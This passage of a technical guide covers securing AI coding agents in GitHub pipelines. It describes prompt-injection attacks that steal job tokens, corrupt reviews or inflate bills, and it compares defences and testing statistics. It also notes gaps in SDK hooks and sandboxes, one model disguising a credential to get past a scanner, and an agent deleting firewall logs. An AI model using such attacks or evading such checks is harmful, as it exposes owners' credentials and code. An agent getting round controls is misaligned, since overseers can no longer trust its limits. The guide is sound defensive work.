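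The account that opens the pull request can also affect the test result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack to the researchers in which text in a failed test's log would lead a build-repairing agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out the pull request details that this workflow checks before it runs. The researchers dropped the attack because only people who could already push code could use it. A test should record whether the agent ran, because a skipped job does no damage and can make it look as if the agent resisted the attack.

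### What simulated tools leave out

Most prompt injection benchmarks simulate the agent's tools. AgentDojo, for example, has 629 security test cases in four simulated applications, and ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate the tools' responses. To see how well such benchmarks predict what happens in a pipeline, Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt ten pipeline tasks in AgentDojo, ToolEmu and a third benchmark, InjecAgent. They tested five models on two jobs, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build. After they removed combinations that at least one simulator could not represent, 69 combinations of attack, model and job remained, which they call channels. On real infrastructure, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69 channels.

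| Simulator | Real attacks found (of 14) | Real attacks missed (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed attacks because they lacked things that exist only on a real runner, such as the file where the checkout step saves the job token. An agent that follows an instruction to read that file on a real runner gets a working token. In a simulator the same command returns nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack even though the model followed the instruction. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it let the agent read a variable or contact an outside server, whereas the real sandbox removed the variable and blocked the connection.

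The agreement figures are almost useless here. Attacks failed on 55 of the 69 channels in live tests, so a program that always answered "safe" would agree with the live results 79.7 percent of the time. InjecAgent and ToolEmu judged every channel safe and got that score. AgentDojo scored lower, although it was the only one to find any real attacks. Its "safe" verdicts were still weak evidence of safety, since 10 of the 57 channels it judged safe were open to attack, or 17.5 percent, compared with 20.3 percent of all 69.

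Isbarov and colleagues point out that nobody designed these benchmarks for pipelines, and that a simulator with realistic runner state would narrow the gap. The choice of tasks also put the simulators at a disadvantage, because six of the ten attacks needed something only a live runner has. AgentDojo's miss rate of 71 percent is therefore weak evidence of how it performs in the settings it was built for.

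GitInject has an offline mode that works without a runner. It rebuilds the agent's prompt from the workflow file and sends it straight to the model. Each attempt takes under five seconds, versus one to two minutes for a live run, so a tester can try many attacks offline and confirm the promising ones live.

### Which attacks get past each defence

Isbarov and colleagues also used GitInject to compare defences. The nine attacks were four attempts to corrupt a review, four to steal a credential and one to run up the owner's bill. The five ordinary tasks were finding a vulnerability, spotting missing tests, dismissing a false alarm about a secret, checking a security fix and noticing outdated documentation. They ran each attack and task five times under each defence.

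| Defence | Successful attacks (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Do not save the job token on disk | 6 | 5 | Theft of the Gemini key, four corrupted reviews, the inflated bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Four corrupted reviews, the inflated bill |
| Remove Markdown files, including guidance files | 3 | 4 | Token theft and a corrupted review through pull request text, the inflated bill |
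| Review only trusted authors' changes | 0 | 4 | Nothing in this set |
| Limit the reviewer to advice | 9 | 4 | Everything, though the agent cannot merge |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 2 | 4 | A corrupted review through pull request text, the inflated bill |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | Nothing in this set |

Keeping the job token off the disk stopped three of the four credential thefts without blocking any ordinary tasks, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it first. The fourth theft also took the Gemini key, which was in the memory of the agent's main process rather than in the file that held the token. Restricting tools stopped all four thefts because each needed a shell command, but it also blocked one ordinary task that needed the shell. Removing Markdown files stopped the six attacks that arrived in guidance files but not the three that arrived in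 the pull request's text. With all three defences, the agent completed as many tasks as with tool restriction alone, so tool restriction and Markdown removal apparently blocked the same task.

Only the author filter stopped the billing attack, because the owner pays as soon as the model reads the pull request. The researchers measured a cost of $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused. Limiting the size of the text before calling the model would reduce the owner's cost per attempt, but the workflow's author has to build that check.

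The table slightly understates the value of limiting the reviewer to advice, which appears to have no benefit there. The restriction only prevents merges, but the researchers counted an attack as successful if it leaked a credential, misled a review or inflated the bill, none of which requires a merge.

The zeros make the protection look stronger than it is, because all nine attacks came through pull requests from outsiders, which the author filter refuses. The filter would not stop a hostile guidance file that somebody had merged earlier. The test set also leaves out attacks through issues, which none of these defences covers.

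Selection also affects the first row, because the researchers tested the defences with attacks that already worked against the chosen workflows and models. The counts can be used to compare defences against known attacks, but not to estimate the share of all possible attacks that each defence would stop. The loss in usefulness is also uncertain, since the difference between four tasks and three is a single task. A project that gets most of its pull requests from outsiders would lose far more to the author filter than the table shows.

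### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with the same probability p in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is `(1 − p)ⁿ`. If a team wants 95 percent confidence, it can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate it cannot rule out is

`p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For five clean runs, this gives 45.1 percent. Isbarov and colleagues give 43.4 percent because they use the two-sided Wilson interval, whose upper limit for zero successes in n runs is `z² / (n + z²)`, with z = 1.96. Both figures are above 40 percent, so five clean runs don't rule out an attack that works two times in five. Such an attack would fail five times in a row about 8 percent of the time.

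Setting p to 1 percent and solving `0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05` gives n ≥ 298.1, so a team needs 299 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same number. The last column of this table assumes that live runs take one to two minutes each and that the team does them one at a time:

| Attack success rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Testing time |
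|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 1 to 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 5 to 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 to 100 hours |

Failure rates well below 1 percent still matter for an agent that runs often. If an agent fails in 0.1 percent of runs, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is `1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰`, or about 63 percent, yet the same agent would have a 74 percent chance of passing all 299 tests. When the failure is exceeding the task without any attacker, every run counts towards the 1,000, and a busy repository could reach that number within weeks. Only runs that face the attack count when the failure depends on one.

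The team has to choose the number of runs before testing starts, because the calculation no longer holds if the team keeps adding runs until the result looks good. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the 1 percent limit. But a single attack that steals credentials is reason enough to fix the workflow, whatever the rate.

When a test finds no errors, the team should also record the error rate as an upper limit instead of zero. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false positives among 20 components and reports an error rate of at most 13.9 percent.

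Checking a repair takes far fewer runs, provided that the attack reliably worked before. Kaur shows that the strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how much likelier that result is from a safe system than from an unsafe one. If an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against a broken workflow and 10 percent against a repaired one, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the workflow is repaired by nine (0.9 / 0.1). By Kaur's calculation, getting the same amount of evidence that a harm rate had fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 percent would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result.

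GitInject's successful attacks are useful for testing whether a fix works. An attack that worked in all five runs has a true success rate of at least 56.6 percent by the Wilson method. If a fix had changed nothing, that attack would fail five times in a row at most about 1.5 percent of the time (0.434⁵). A team should therefore keep every attack that has ever worked and run it again after each fix. The team learns very little when an attack that has never worked anywhere fails again.

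### Attackers who learn from failure

These calculations assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one attack are hardly independent. On GitHub, every attack that Isbarov and colleagues repeated gave the same result in all five runs. For this reason, the researchers counted the five runs of a channel as one observation in the simulator comparison. A team that runs one hostile message 299 times learns a lot about how the agent handles that message but little about how it handles others. The team can vary the wording, the task and the repository, but the 1 percent limit will still apply only to the kinds of attack it tried.

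A real attacker also changes the message after each failure. The chance of success can then rise from one attempt to the next, so there is no fixed p to put a limit on. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on agents that browse the web, starting with hostile text taken mostly from real websites. After each failed attempt, one model worked out why the attack had failed and another rewrote the text. The original texts succeeded on a few percent of tasks, while the rewritten ones averaged 78.79 percent across the agents tested and reached 95.41 percent against the most vulnerable.

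Web browsing differs from pipeline work. The rewriting program also received the agent's response each time, but an attacker can get much the same feedback from a private copy of a public workflow.

Testing only with fixed attacks can also make defences look better than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each target, tested five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on GPT-4o-mini. Only one of them, Progent, held up against the new attacks. PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, had blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0 percent of the new ones succeed.

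GitInject can also run such a search, using a model that rewrites an attack according to whether earlier versions worked. A failed search is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, describes a search that never succeeded against most of the models and defences tested. Because the search had no partial success to build on, *RAISED* does not count the result as evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers. A team whose search fails in this way can report the number of attempts and the attacking model, but it has no basis for stating a success rate.

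Limits enforced by code do not have this problem, because rewriting a message cannot give a job token a permission that the token lacks.

### A routine for testing and retesting

Static scanning of workflow files is fast enough to run on every change. Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes on one large server. However, a scanner finds flaws only in agents it recognises, and it can miss flaws when its descriptions of actions are out of date or when a workflow's scripts are in other files.

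Agents are also becoming harder to recognise. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) traced the history of agent workflows in more than 6,000 repositories. The share of new agent workflows that used a vendor's ready-made action fell from 73.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, because more of them called the agent from a command line or used GitHub Agentic Workflows. Before trusting a clean scan, an engineer should check that the scanner found the agent.

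The team then runs live tests. It copies the workflow to a temporary repository with the same settings as the real one, gives it worthless credentials and a spending limit, and attacks it from an account with no privileges. It should also attack a second copy with the defences removed. If a known attack fails there too, the test is probably broken.

The same test has to include ordinary tasks, because an agent that refused all work would pass most attack tests. Ordinary tasks also catch a gradual loss of quality. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that new versions of a coding agent's harness had made the agent worse. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none ran the agent on representative coding work or checked how many tokens it used, so they could not have caught the decline before release.

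The results describe one combination of model, harness and workflow. When any of these changes, the team has to repeat at least some of the tests:

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The workflow file, its permissions or its trigger | Static scan, all live attacks, ordinary tasks |
| The harness, or the action that contains it | Permission checks, all live attacks, ordinary tasks |
| The model | All live attacks, a new search for attacks, ordinary tasks |
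| Nothing that the team knows of | A small sample of live attacks and ordinary tasks, on a schedule |

A newer model can behave worse in a way nobody thought to check. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models keep the small tests that Python programmers write inside a function's documentation. Anthropic's Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. A team that upgraded from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5 could have lost tests without any drop in the quality of its other code.

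*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing the harness by recording the permission system's decisions on thousands of possible requests and rechecking them after every change. Someone then has to approve each decision that differs. The test is fast because it requires no model calls, and it would reveal an update that allowed a previously forbidden command.

Many teams would not know that their harness had changed. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 24 percent of the ready-made agent actions in workflows started by issues or comments were pinned to an exact commit. The vendor can change the code of the rest at any time. Pinning lets a team test an update before adopting it, but it also delays security fixes, such as the one that stopped Anthropic's action from starting tool servers listed in an outsider's pull request. Teams that pin actions therefore need someone to watch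 for updates and test them promptly.

The model and the vendor's servers can change even when the action is pinned. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGENT-RISK* that earlier logs stop being representative if a vendor changes the model without changing its name. Scheduled tests are the main way to detect such a change. They should also cover any new kind of file that the harness has begun to treat as instructions, since an old set of attacks will not include it.

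Teams should store each result with the model, the harness version, the workflow's commit and a date for the next test. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) recommends similar records for the rules that teams write after an agent makes a mistake, because nothing signals when a new model makes a rule obsolete.

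## What an agent SDK supplies and what the builder must add

Some teams want an agent that no vendor's action provides, such as one that queries an internal test database or returns structured data instead of a comment. They can build it on an agent SDK, a library that supplies a vendor's agent loop, tools and permission system. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes the Claude Agent SDK, which runs the Claude Code program inside a Python or TypeScript application that the builder operates. Anthropic built the Claude Code action on the same SDK, so comparing the two shows which protections only the action provides.

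### The loop and its limits

An application starts the agent by calling `query()`. The SDK launches Claude Code as a separate process with its own shell, working directory and session files. Claude then requests tools and reads their results until it replies without requesting any. Each pass through this loop is called a turn.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests in a login module. Claude runs the tests in the first turn and reads two files in the second. It edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, then reports in the fourth. A two-turn cap would have ended the run before the edit.

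The SDK limits turns and spending only if the builder sets caps. The spending cap is approximate because the cost of a response is known only after Claude Code receives it, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of one response plus whatever its subagents are spending. If an application feeds new messages into a running session, a message still waiting when the agent reaches the turn cap starts a new turn count. The spending total carries over, so an agent that receives issue comments this way needs the spending cap.

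An agent can also lose instructions during a long run. When the conversation nears the model's size limit, the SDK replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit a rule from the opening prompt such as "leave the release scripts alone". Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the SDK includes in every request. But in a pipeline that checks out strangers' pull requests, a stranger may have written that file. It is safer to put the rule in the system prompt, and safer still to enforce it with a permission check, which does not depend on the rule being in the model's context.

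### Six steps for each tool request

The SDK includes Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. When Claude requests a tool, Claude Code goes through six steps in a fixed order, according to Anthropic:

1. **Hooks.** The builder's own functions examine the request and can deny it. If a hook approves it, the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** A matching rule blocks the request in every permission mode.
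3. **Ask rules.** A matching rule sends the request to the approval callback, a function in the application that approves or refuses it.
4. **Permission mode.** Some modes approve the request at this point.
5. **Allow rules.** A matching rule approves the request. Claude Code also approves requests that need no permission, such as reading a file in the working directory.
6. **Approval callback.** The application decides any request that is still open.

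In a desktop application, the callback can show the request to a person and wait for a click. In a pipeline nobody is there to click, so the outcome depends on the mode:

| Mode | What happens to a request that needs approval when no rule or hook has settled it |
|---|---|
| `default` | Claude Code denies it unless the application's callback approves it |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies it without consulting the callback |
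| `acceptEdits` | Claude Code approves most file changes in the working directory and treats other requests as in `default` |
| `plan` | File edits go to the callback, and a model may review shell commands and web requests |
| `auto` | A model approves or blocks actions such as shell commands and network requests |
| `bypassPermissions` | Claude Code approves it, apart from a short list of exceptions |

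The `default` permission mode is safe without a callback because Claude Code denies the permission request. A callback copied from a desktop application could leave the job waiting for a user's answer until GitHub stops it. The `dontAsk` mode avoids this wait and suits most unattended agents.

A hook can also defer a request. The run then ends with a result that identifies the deferred tool, and the application can resume the run once a person has decided. This would suit a pipeline agent that occasionally needs permission for something unusual. However, GitHub discards its hosted runners after each job, so the builder has to save the session's transcript and the working files elsewhere before the job ends. The SDK's storage adapter copies only the transcript.

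After a denial, Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach is often useful, but it can also mean bypassing a control, as the OpenAI model did when it disguised a credential to get past a scanner. An application can count denials in the agent's message stream and end the run after a few.

### Rules that do less than their names suggest

The option `allowed_tools` approves the listed tools in advance but doesn't limit the agent to them. If a builder lists only the file-reading tool and chooses `bypassPermissions`, Claude can still edit files and run shell commands. In `dontAsk` mode the list is much closer to a limit, although read-only shell commands and subagents still run without approval. The reliable way to remove a tool is to name it in `disallowed_tools`, which hides a built-in tool from Claude entirely.

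A file-path rule that begins with `Edit` covers every built-in tool that writes files, but one that begins with `Write` matches nothing, so a deny rule written as `Write(path)` gives no protection. Even a correct rule stops only Claude's file tools and the shell writes that Claude Code recognises. A script that Claude runs can still open the file, and blocking that requires restrictions at the operating-system level.

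Each of these mistakes would show up in a test that requests the forbidden action and checks for a denial. A builder should write one such test for every deny rule.

### Hooks before and after a tool call

A hook can apply checks that are too specific for a rule, such as whether an issue number matches the one that started the run. Anthropic's guide to hooks gives an example that stops Claude's editing tools from changing `.env` files, which often hold passwords. According to the guide, this hook does not run when Claude changes the file through the shell, and on Windows it misses paths written with backslashes.

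Claude Code blocks a tool call if a hook takes too long, but if the hook crashes or returns nothing, the call continues to the remaining permission steps, where an allow rule may approve it. So a bug in a security check can disable the check while the agent keeps working. Recent versions have an `onFailure` option that blocks the call instead, and any hook that guards something important should use it. The option cannot help if the hook catches its own error and returns an empty answer, which Claude Code treats as "no objection".

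When several hooks check the same request, they run in parallel and the strictest decision applies, so a team can add a hook without weakening an existing one.

A hook that runs after a tool call cannot undo the action, but it can change the result before Claude reads it. A builder could use one to remove hidden text from an issue or mask a password in a command's output. If the hook times out, Claude Code gives Claude the original result. A safer option is a custom tool that fetches the issue, cleans its text, and returns nothing if cleaning fails.

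### Project settings and tool servers

By default, the SDK loads the same files as Claude Code on a developer's computer, which Anthropic lists as user, project and local settings, CLAUDE.md, and the skills, agents and commands in the `.claude/` directory. A project's settings file can contain permission rules and hooks that run shell commands. Anthropic puts conditions on when a project's allow rules take effect, but loading a stranger's settings is still a poor default for an agent that reviews that stranger's pull request.

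An earlier edition of the same guide, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code features in the SDK*, described the opposite default, in which the SDK loaded no settings from files unless the builder asked for them. A builder who relied on that default could have begun loading these files just by updating the SDK. Setting the option explicitly avoids depending on either default.

Setting `settingSources: []` turns off the user, project and local settings, including any deny rules the team keeps in the project's settings file, so those rules should move into the application's code. The builder can read the project's conventions from the base branch and pass them in the system prompt.

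Some inputs load regardless, including an organisation's centrally managed settings, a global configuration file in the home directory, and Claude's automatic memory, which goes into the system prompt. A fresh hosted runner has no memory from earlier runs, but on a runner that a company keeps between jobs, notes saved while the agent handled a stranger's issue could influence a later run with more access. The builder has to turn this memory off with a separate setting.

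An allow rule for MCP servers, which are external tool servers, must name the server. It can approve all of that server's tools or only those whose names share a prefix. Claude Code ignores a rule that would approve every server at once. Prefix rules still need care, because a server's next version might add a more powerful tool with the same prefix.

A server can label its tools "read-only" or "destructive". Anthropic describes these labels as hints that applications should not rely on for security decisions, since nothing stops a tool labelled "read-only" from making changes. The builder has to inspect the server's code or limit its credentials.

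Custom tools can be the SDK's best safety feature. A builder can replace the shell with one tool that runs the project's tests and another that submits a label from a fixed list. The application then has to check only a few arguments instead of thousands of possible commands.

### Isolation, credentials and logs

Permission rules determine whether Claude Code carries out a request, and a sandbox limits what a process can do once it runs. Anthropic says Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that restricts file and network access. A builder should test that the sandbox is active on the runner by trying to access a forbidden file and a forbidden domain.

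A sandbox around the shell does not cover Claude's other tools. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that the file-reading tool can still reveal a secret stored in the project directory. The network filter also has a known gap. It checks the destination name the program supplies but does not decrypt the traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted domain and reach another site on the same content-delivery network.

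Running the whole application in a container isolates all the agent's tools. In the strongest container setup Anthropic describes, the container has no network connection and connects to an outside proxy through a local socket. The proxy checks each destination, adds credentials and records the request. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. Anthropic suggests gVisor, which adds a layer between the container and the kernel, or a virtual machine when the agent handles untrusted material. A hosted runner is already a virtual machine, but it does not separate the agent from other steps and credentials in the same job.

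In the TypeScript SDK, the environment variables that a builder passes to Claude Code replace those inherited from the application, whereas the Python SDK adds them to the inherited ones. A Python builder who passes a short list, expecting Claude Code to see nothing else, still gives it every secret in the job's environment. Anthropic recommends keeping tool credentials out of that environment and adding them at a proxy.

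Claude Code writes a transcript to local disk, and the builder has to move it before the runner shuts down. The SDK can copy transcripts to outside storage, but if it cannot deliver a batch, it drops the batch, emits an error message and continues. A team that needs complete records should treat that message as a reason to end the run. The SDK can also export activity data to a monitoring system. By default, these exports omit prompt text and tool inputs, which protects privacy but leaves out much of what an investigator would want to know.

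### The action, the base action and the SDK

A workflow can use Anthropic's agent through the finished action, a lower-level base action or the SDK. The finished action, `claude-code-action`, checks who triggered the run and restores configuration files from the base branch. Its documentation, *Security*, lists further protections. The action strips hidden text from what it passes to Claude, though text hidden in new ways may get through. A workflow's author can choose whose comments Claude receives. By default, Claude pushes its changes to a new branch and posts a link that a person must click to open a pull request.

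The base action, `claude-code-base-action`, installs Claude Code and runs it with the inputs the workflow provides. It neither checks who triggered the run nor restores configuration, so its caller must ensure that the working directory and the prompt are trustworthy. Some callers do not, and Wang and colleagues found exploitable flaws far more often in workflows that use the base action than in those that use the finished action.

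A program built on the SDK starts with even less, because the SDK has no built-in concept of a GitHub event. If the builder's code copies an issue into the prompt, the SDK cannot distinguish a maintainer's request from a stranger's text.

| Task | Finished action | Base action | SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger checks | The action checks for write access and rejects bots; the author sets exceptions | Workflow author | Builder |
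| Input cleaning | The action strips hidden text; the author can filter comments by user | Workflow author | Builder |
| Configuration | The action restores known files from the base branch | Workflow author, who must supply a trusted directory | Builder, who chooses the directory and which settings to load |
| Credentials | The action obtains a short-lived token for one repository; the author supplies the model key | Workflow author | Builder, preferably through a proxy |
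| Sandbox | The author chooses the runner; the action adds some isolation when people without write access can start it | Workflow author | Builder |
| Write limits | The action leaves opening the pull request to a person; the author sets tools and permissions | Workflow author | Builder, through rules, hooks, custom tools and token permissions |
| Logs | The action hides full tool output by default; the author arranges storage | Workflow author | Builder |

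The finished action still leaves work to the workflow author. For example, enabling GitHub's debug mode turns off the action's log protection, which exposes the full output to the public if the repository is public. The added isolation in the sandbox row makes what Anthropic calls a "best-effort" attempt to strip secrets from Claude's commands. It also hides other processes if the runner has the necessary software.

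A job token is safer than a personal access token at every layer. Anthropic warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to recover a fixed token piece by piece over several runs. A job token changes with each run, so pieces recovered from earlier runs are useless.

### Checking another vendor's SDK

A builder cannot assume that OpenAI's Codex SDK or GitHub's Copilot SDK has Anthropic's defaults. A builder also cannot infer an SDK's protections from the vendor's finished products, because an action can add protections that the underlying SDK lacks, such as a proxy for the model key.

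A builder can check the most important defaults of any SDK in an afternoon, using worthless credentials:

- Put a harmless instruction in the project's guidance file and see whether the agent follows it.
- Have the agent request a tool that nobody has approved, with no callback in place.
- Make a security hook crash and see whether the tool call continues.
- List the environment variables that the agent's commands can read.
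- Run a known sequence of actions and try to reconstruct it from the logs.

The answers belong in the automated tests, since a later version may change them.

### Flaws that come with the harness

Applications built on an SDK inherit both its fixes and its flaws. Anthropic's hooks guide describes a flaw that could have affected any application built on Claude Code. Before version 2.1.208, if an application interrupted a run while a hook was still examining a tool call, the call could still proceed. Builders might have relied on that interruption as an emergency stop, and they could not have fixed the problem by changing their own hooks because the fault was in Claude Code itself.

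Most installations of the SDK include a specific version of Claude Code for each SDK version, so a team that pins the SDK also pins Claude Code and keeps its flaws. For instance, if the included copy is older than 2.1.128, its file-reading tool can still expose the model key. The builder has to check both version numbers, because an advisory about Claude Code may not mention the SDK.

Advisories also may not cover code that repeats a product's mistake. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, lists the Claude Code action as the product affected by a flaw that let a pull request start its own tool servers. A custom program that checks out a pull request, loads project settings and enables every project server would have much the same flaw. An automated dependency scan would probably miss it because the program does not use the action.

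Public vulnerability records can appear late and disagree about the fixed version. Tenable (2026) reported what appears to be the same flaw to Anthropic on 12 February 2026, but OSV didn't publish its record until 16 July. OSV gives 1.0.74 as the fixed version and Tenable gives 1.0.78, so a team that pins a version between the two should move to at least 1.0.78. A team that waited for the OSV record before updating may have run the vulnerable code long after a fix was available.

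Updating without tests is also risky. The reversed default for project settings would have made an agent load more than before. Permission behaviour has changed too. An older edition of Anthropic's guide *Configure permissions* says that `bypassPermissions` approves everything that reaches that step, while the current edition lists exceptions. The exceptions are an improvement, but they could stop an unattended job that depended on the old behaviour.

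Anthropic advises builders to install the SDK's patch releases continuously and to read the changelog before a larger update. For an agent with valuable credentials, a sensible compromise is to pin the version and have a bot propose each update as a pull request, so that the permission tests and known attacks run against the update before anyone merges it.

### When building is worth it

The main advantage of building with the SDK is that the team's most important controls become ordinary code. A hook that decides whether a request is acceptable is a function, so tests can call it directly. The team can keep the tool list, deny rules and prompt in one reviewed file, and can use a custom tool to remove whole classes of action. A workflow author who uses the finished GitHub Action can configure some of this but depends on Anthropic's code for the rest.

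That dependence also has benefits. RyotaK, Tenable, Microsoft and Jha all found faults in the action or in Claude Code, and Anthropic fixed most of them. A team that writes its own trigger check could easily repeat the action's mistakes of trusting every GitHub App or letting a later event change which comments the agent reads. Few outside researchers will examine a private program that one company uses, so a lack of reported flaws is weak evidence that it has none.

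For common jobs, such as answering maintainers' requests or reviewing colleagues' pull requests, the ready-made action is usually the better choice. The SDK makes more sense when the team can give the agent a much narrower job than the action does. For example, an agent that reads one issue, has no shell and returns one label does not need a general system for judging commands. The team still needs to add a trigger check and a separate step that applies the label, but both can be short enough to review line by line.

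The base action is harder to justify in a public repository because it omits protections that the finished action has. Its user has to rebuild them before the agent can safely read anything from a stranger. It is more reasonable for a scheduled job in a private repository, where the prompt is fixed and the agent reads only merged code.

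## An assurance case for an agent built on an SDK

Suppose a company sells an accounting program in Europe and builds an agent to keep the program's third-party packages up to date. Ordinary update bots already change version numbers. The company wants its agent to also read a package's release notes and rewrite any company code that the new version would break.

The agent's workflow runs every weeknight in GitHub Actions as three jobs on separate machines. In the first job, an application built on an agent SDK picks one outdated package. The agent then reads the release notes, edits the code, runs the tests and submits a patch. This job can read the repository but not write to it. The second job rejects any patch that changes workflows, existing tests, guidance files or CODEOWNERS. If the patch passes, the job opens a pull request through the company's own GitHub App. The third job runs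 protected tests on the pull request, and a person then reviews it.

Strangers write the release notes. They also write the packages, whose code runs when the agent installs them or starts the tests, so a malicious package can attack the run without fooling the model. The company therefore assumes that an attacker may control everything in the agent's container, and it makes four claims:

1. No outsider can get unreviewed code onto the main branch.
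2. A misled run cannot expose a credential that outlives the run.
3. An investigator can trace every merged change to its request and session.
4. The agent's changes meet the same quality bar as other changes.

Each claim needs an argument, evidence, a stated assumption and a finding that would defeat it. Writing that finding down in advance makes it harder to explain away.

### Unreviewed code on the main branch

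The argument for the first claim is that the agent's job has no credential that can push. The GitHub App in the second job can push to new branches, but GitHub's rules for the main branch require approval from an all-human team, and any new commit cancels that approval.

The company collects two kinds of evidence. Every night, a script compares the branch's settings with an approved copy. In a test repository with the same settings, another script tries to push to the main branch with each job's credentials and to merge a pull request that nobody has approved. All these attempts have to fail.

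The claim assumes that each approval comes from a person who looked at the change. The company can forbid developers to share their logins with agents, but it cannot prove that none do. A single commit on the main branch without a genuine human approval would defeat the claim. One approval is enough here, although level 4 of SLSA's source track would require two for an agent's pull request.

The claim also doesn't cover code inside the company's dependencies. An update may change only a version number and a hash in the repository, while the new version contains thousands of lines that nobody at the company has read. That code never enters the main branch, so the claim could be true even if a malicious package reached the company's customers. The case should state this gap. The company can reduce the risk by waiting a week or two before adopting new versions, except for urgent security fixes,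 to give others time to discover a malicious release.

### Credentials that outlive the run

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries co-wrote, advises replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. The company's second claim depends on this approach. The first machine has a read-only job token and a short-lived login to the model service, which a proxy holds outside the agent's container. The app's private key outlives the run, but it is on the second machine, which handles the patch as data and never executes it.

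To test this, the company installs a harmless package of its own that searches the agent's container for credentials, then checks whether any it finds would still work the next day. This test is better evidence than the workflow file because it also catches credentials that an earlier step left behind.

The claim depends on the container being secure and the tokens having the right limits. GitHub acknowledges that its own staged-write system does not protect against a token with too many permissions.

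A single long-lived credential that the agent can reach would defeat the claim. So would a cache shared with the release workflow, as in the Cline case. The company's release workflow therefore builds without caches, and a nightly check confirms that it still does.

Even if the claim holds, a malicious package could copy the company's private code to any outside address that the firewall allows.

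### From a merged change back to its session

The second job writes the run's number into the commit message, so the agent cannot choose the number. A required check then blocks the merge unless the run's transcript is in separate storage. Nobody requests a nightly run, so instead of a request the company records the schedule, the package chosen and the exact version of the agent's code.

Checking every merged change takes little effort, so the company doesn't need to sample. Each week, a script looks up the run, transcript and approver for every commit by the app. If any record is missing, the claim fails. The script cannot find work that an agent did under a developer's name, so the claim covers only changes made through this pipeline.

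The claim also assumes that the records are genuine. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an update agent with write access to a company's whole file system. In its example, an insider asks the agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The directorate's guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs. The accounting company's storage accepts new transcripts but no deletions, but the SDK first writes each transcript on the machine where package code runs, and a malicious package might alter it there. The proxy keeps its own log of the model's requests and responses, and any mismatch between that log and the transcripts would also defeat the claim.

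An investigator with a complete transcript still cannot repeat the run. According to the same guidance, agents can act differently even when their prompts appear identical.

### The same quality bar

The fourth claim needs a number before anybody can test it. The company could compare how often it has to revert or repair an update within 30 days when the agent wrote it and when a developer did. Suppose developers' updates need this 4 percent of the time. If p is that rate and δ is the largest gap the company will accept, the number of updates it needs from each group is roughly

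`n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²`

With z_α = 1.645, an agent that is worse than the developers by exactly δ has a 5 percent chance of passing, and with z_β = 0.84, an agent as good as them has an 80 percent chance.

If the company accepts a gap of five percentage points, it needs about 190 updates from each group. At five merged updates a week, the agent would take about nine months to produce its 190. A gap of two points needs about 1,190 updates from each group, which would take the agent more than four years, and the company will almost certainly have changed models by then. Live results can therefore support only a loose claim, since a five-point gap would let the agent's updates fail more than twice as often as the developers'.

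The company can get results faster by having the agent redo 200 updates that its developers have already made, then checking the work with tests that the agent cannot see. Maintainers should also review a sample of the patches without knowing who wrote each one, because they often reject patches that pass tests.

Both methods assume a fair comparison. If developers keep the difficult upgrades for themselves, the agent will look better than it is. A measured gap clearly above five points or a pattern of code written to satisfy particular tests would defeat the claim.

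### Enforced claims and behavioural claims

The first three claims rest mostly on enforced limits, where software outside the model blocks an action whatever the model outputs. An engineer can test such a limit by attempting the forbidden action. The result should stay the same as long as the settings do, so the engineer can learn a lot from a few attempts, and one successful attack disproves the claim.

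The fourth claim depends on what the model writes for packages it has not seen yet. A single update can't show whether the next one will be good or whether the agent is worse than a developer. Only a failure rate measured over many varied updates can support or defeat the claim.

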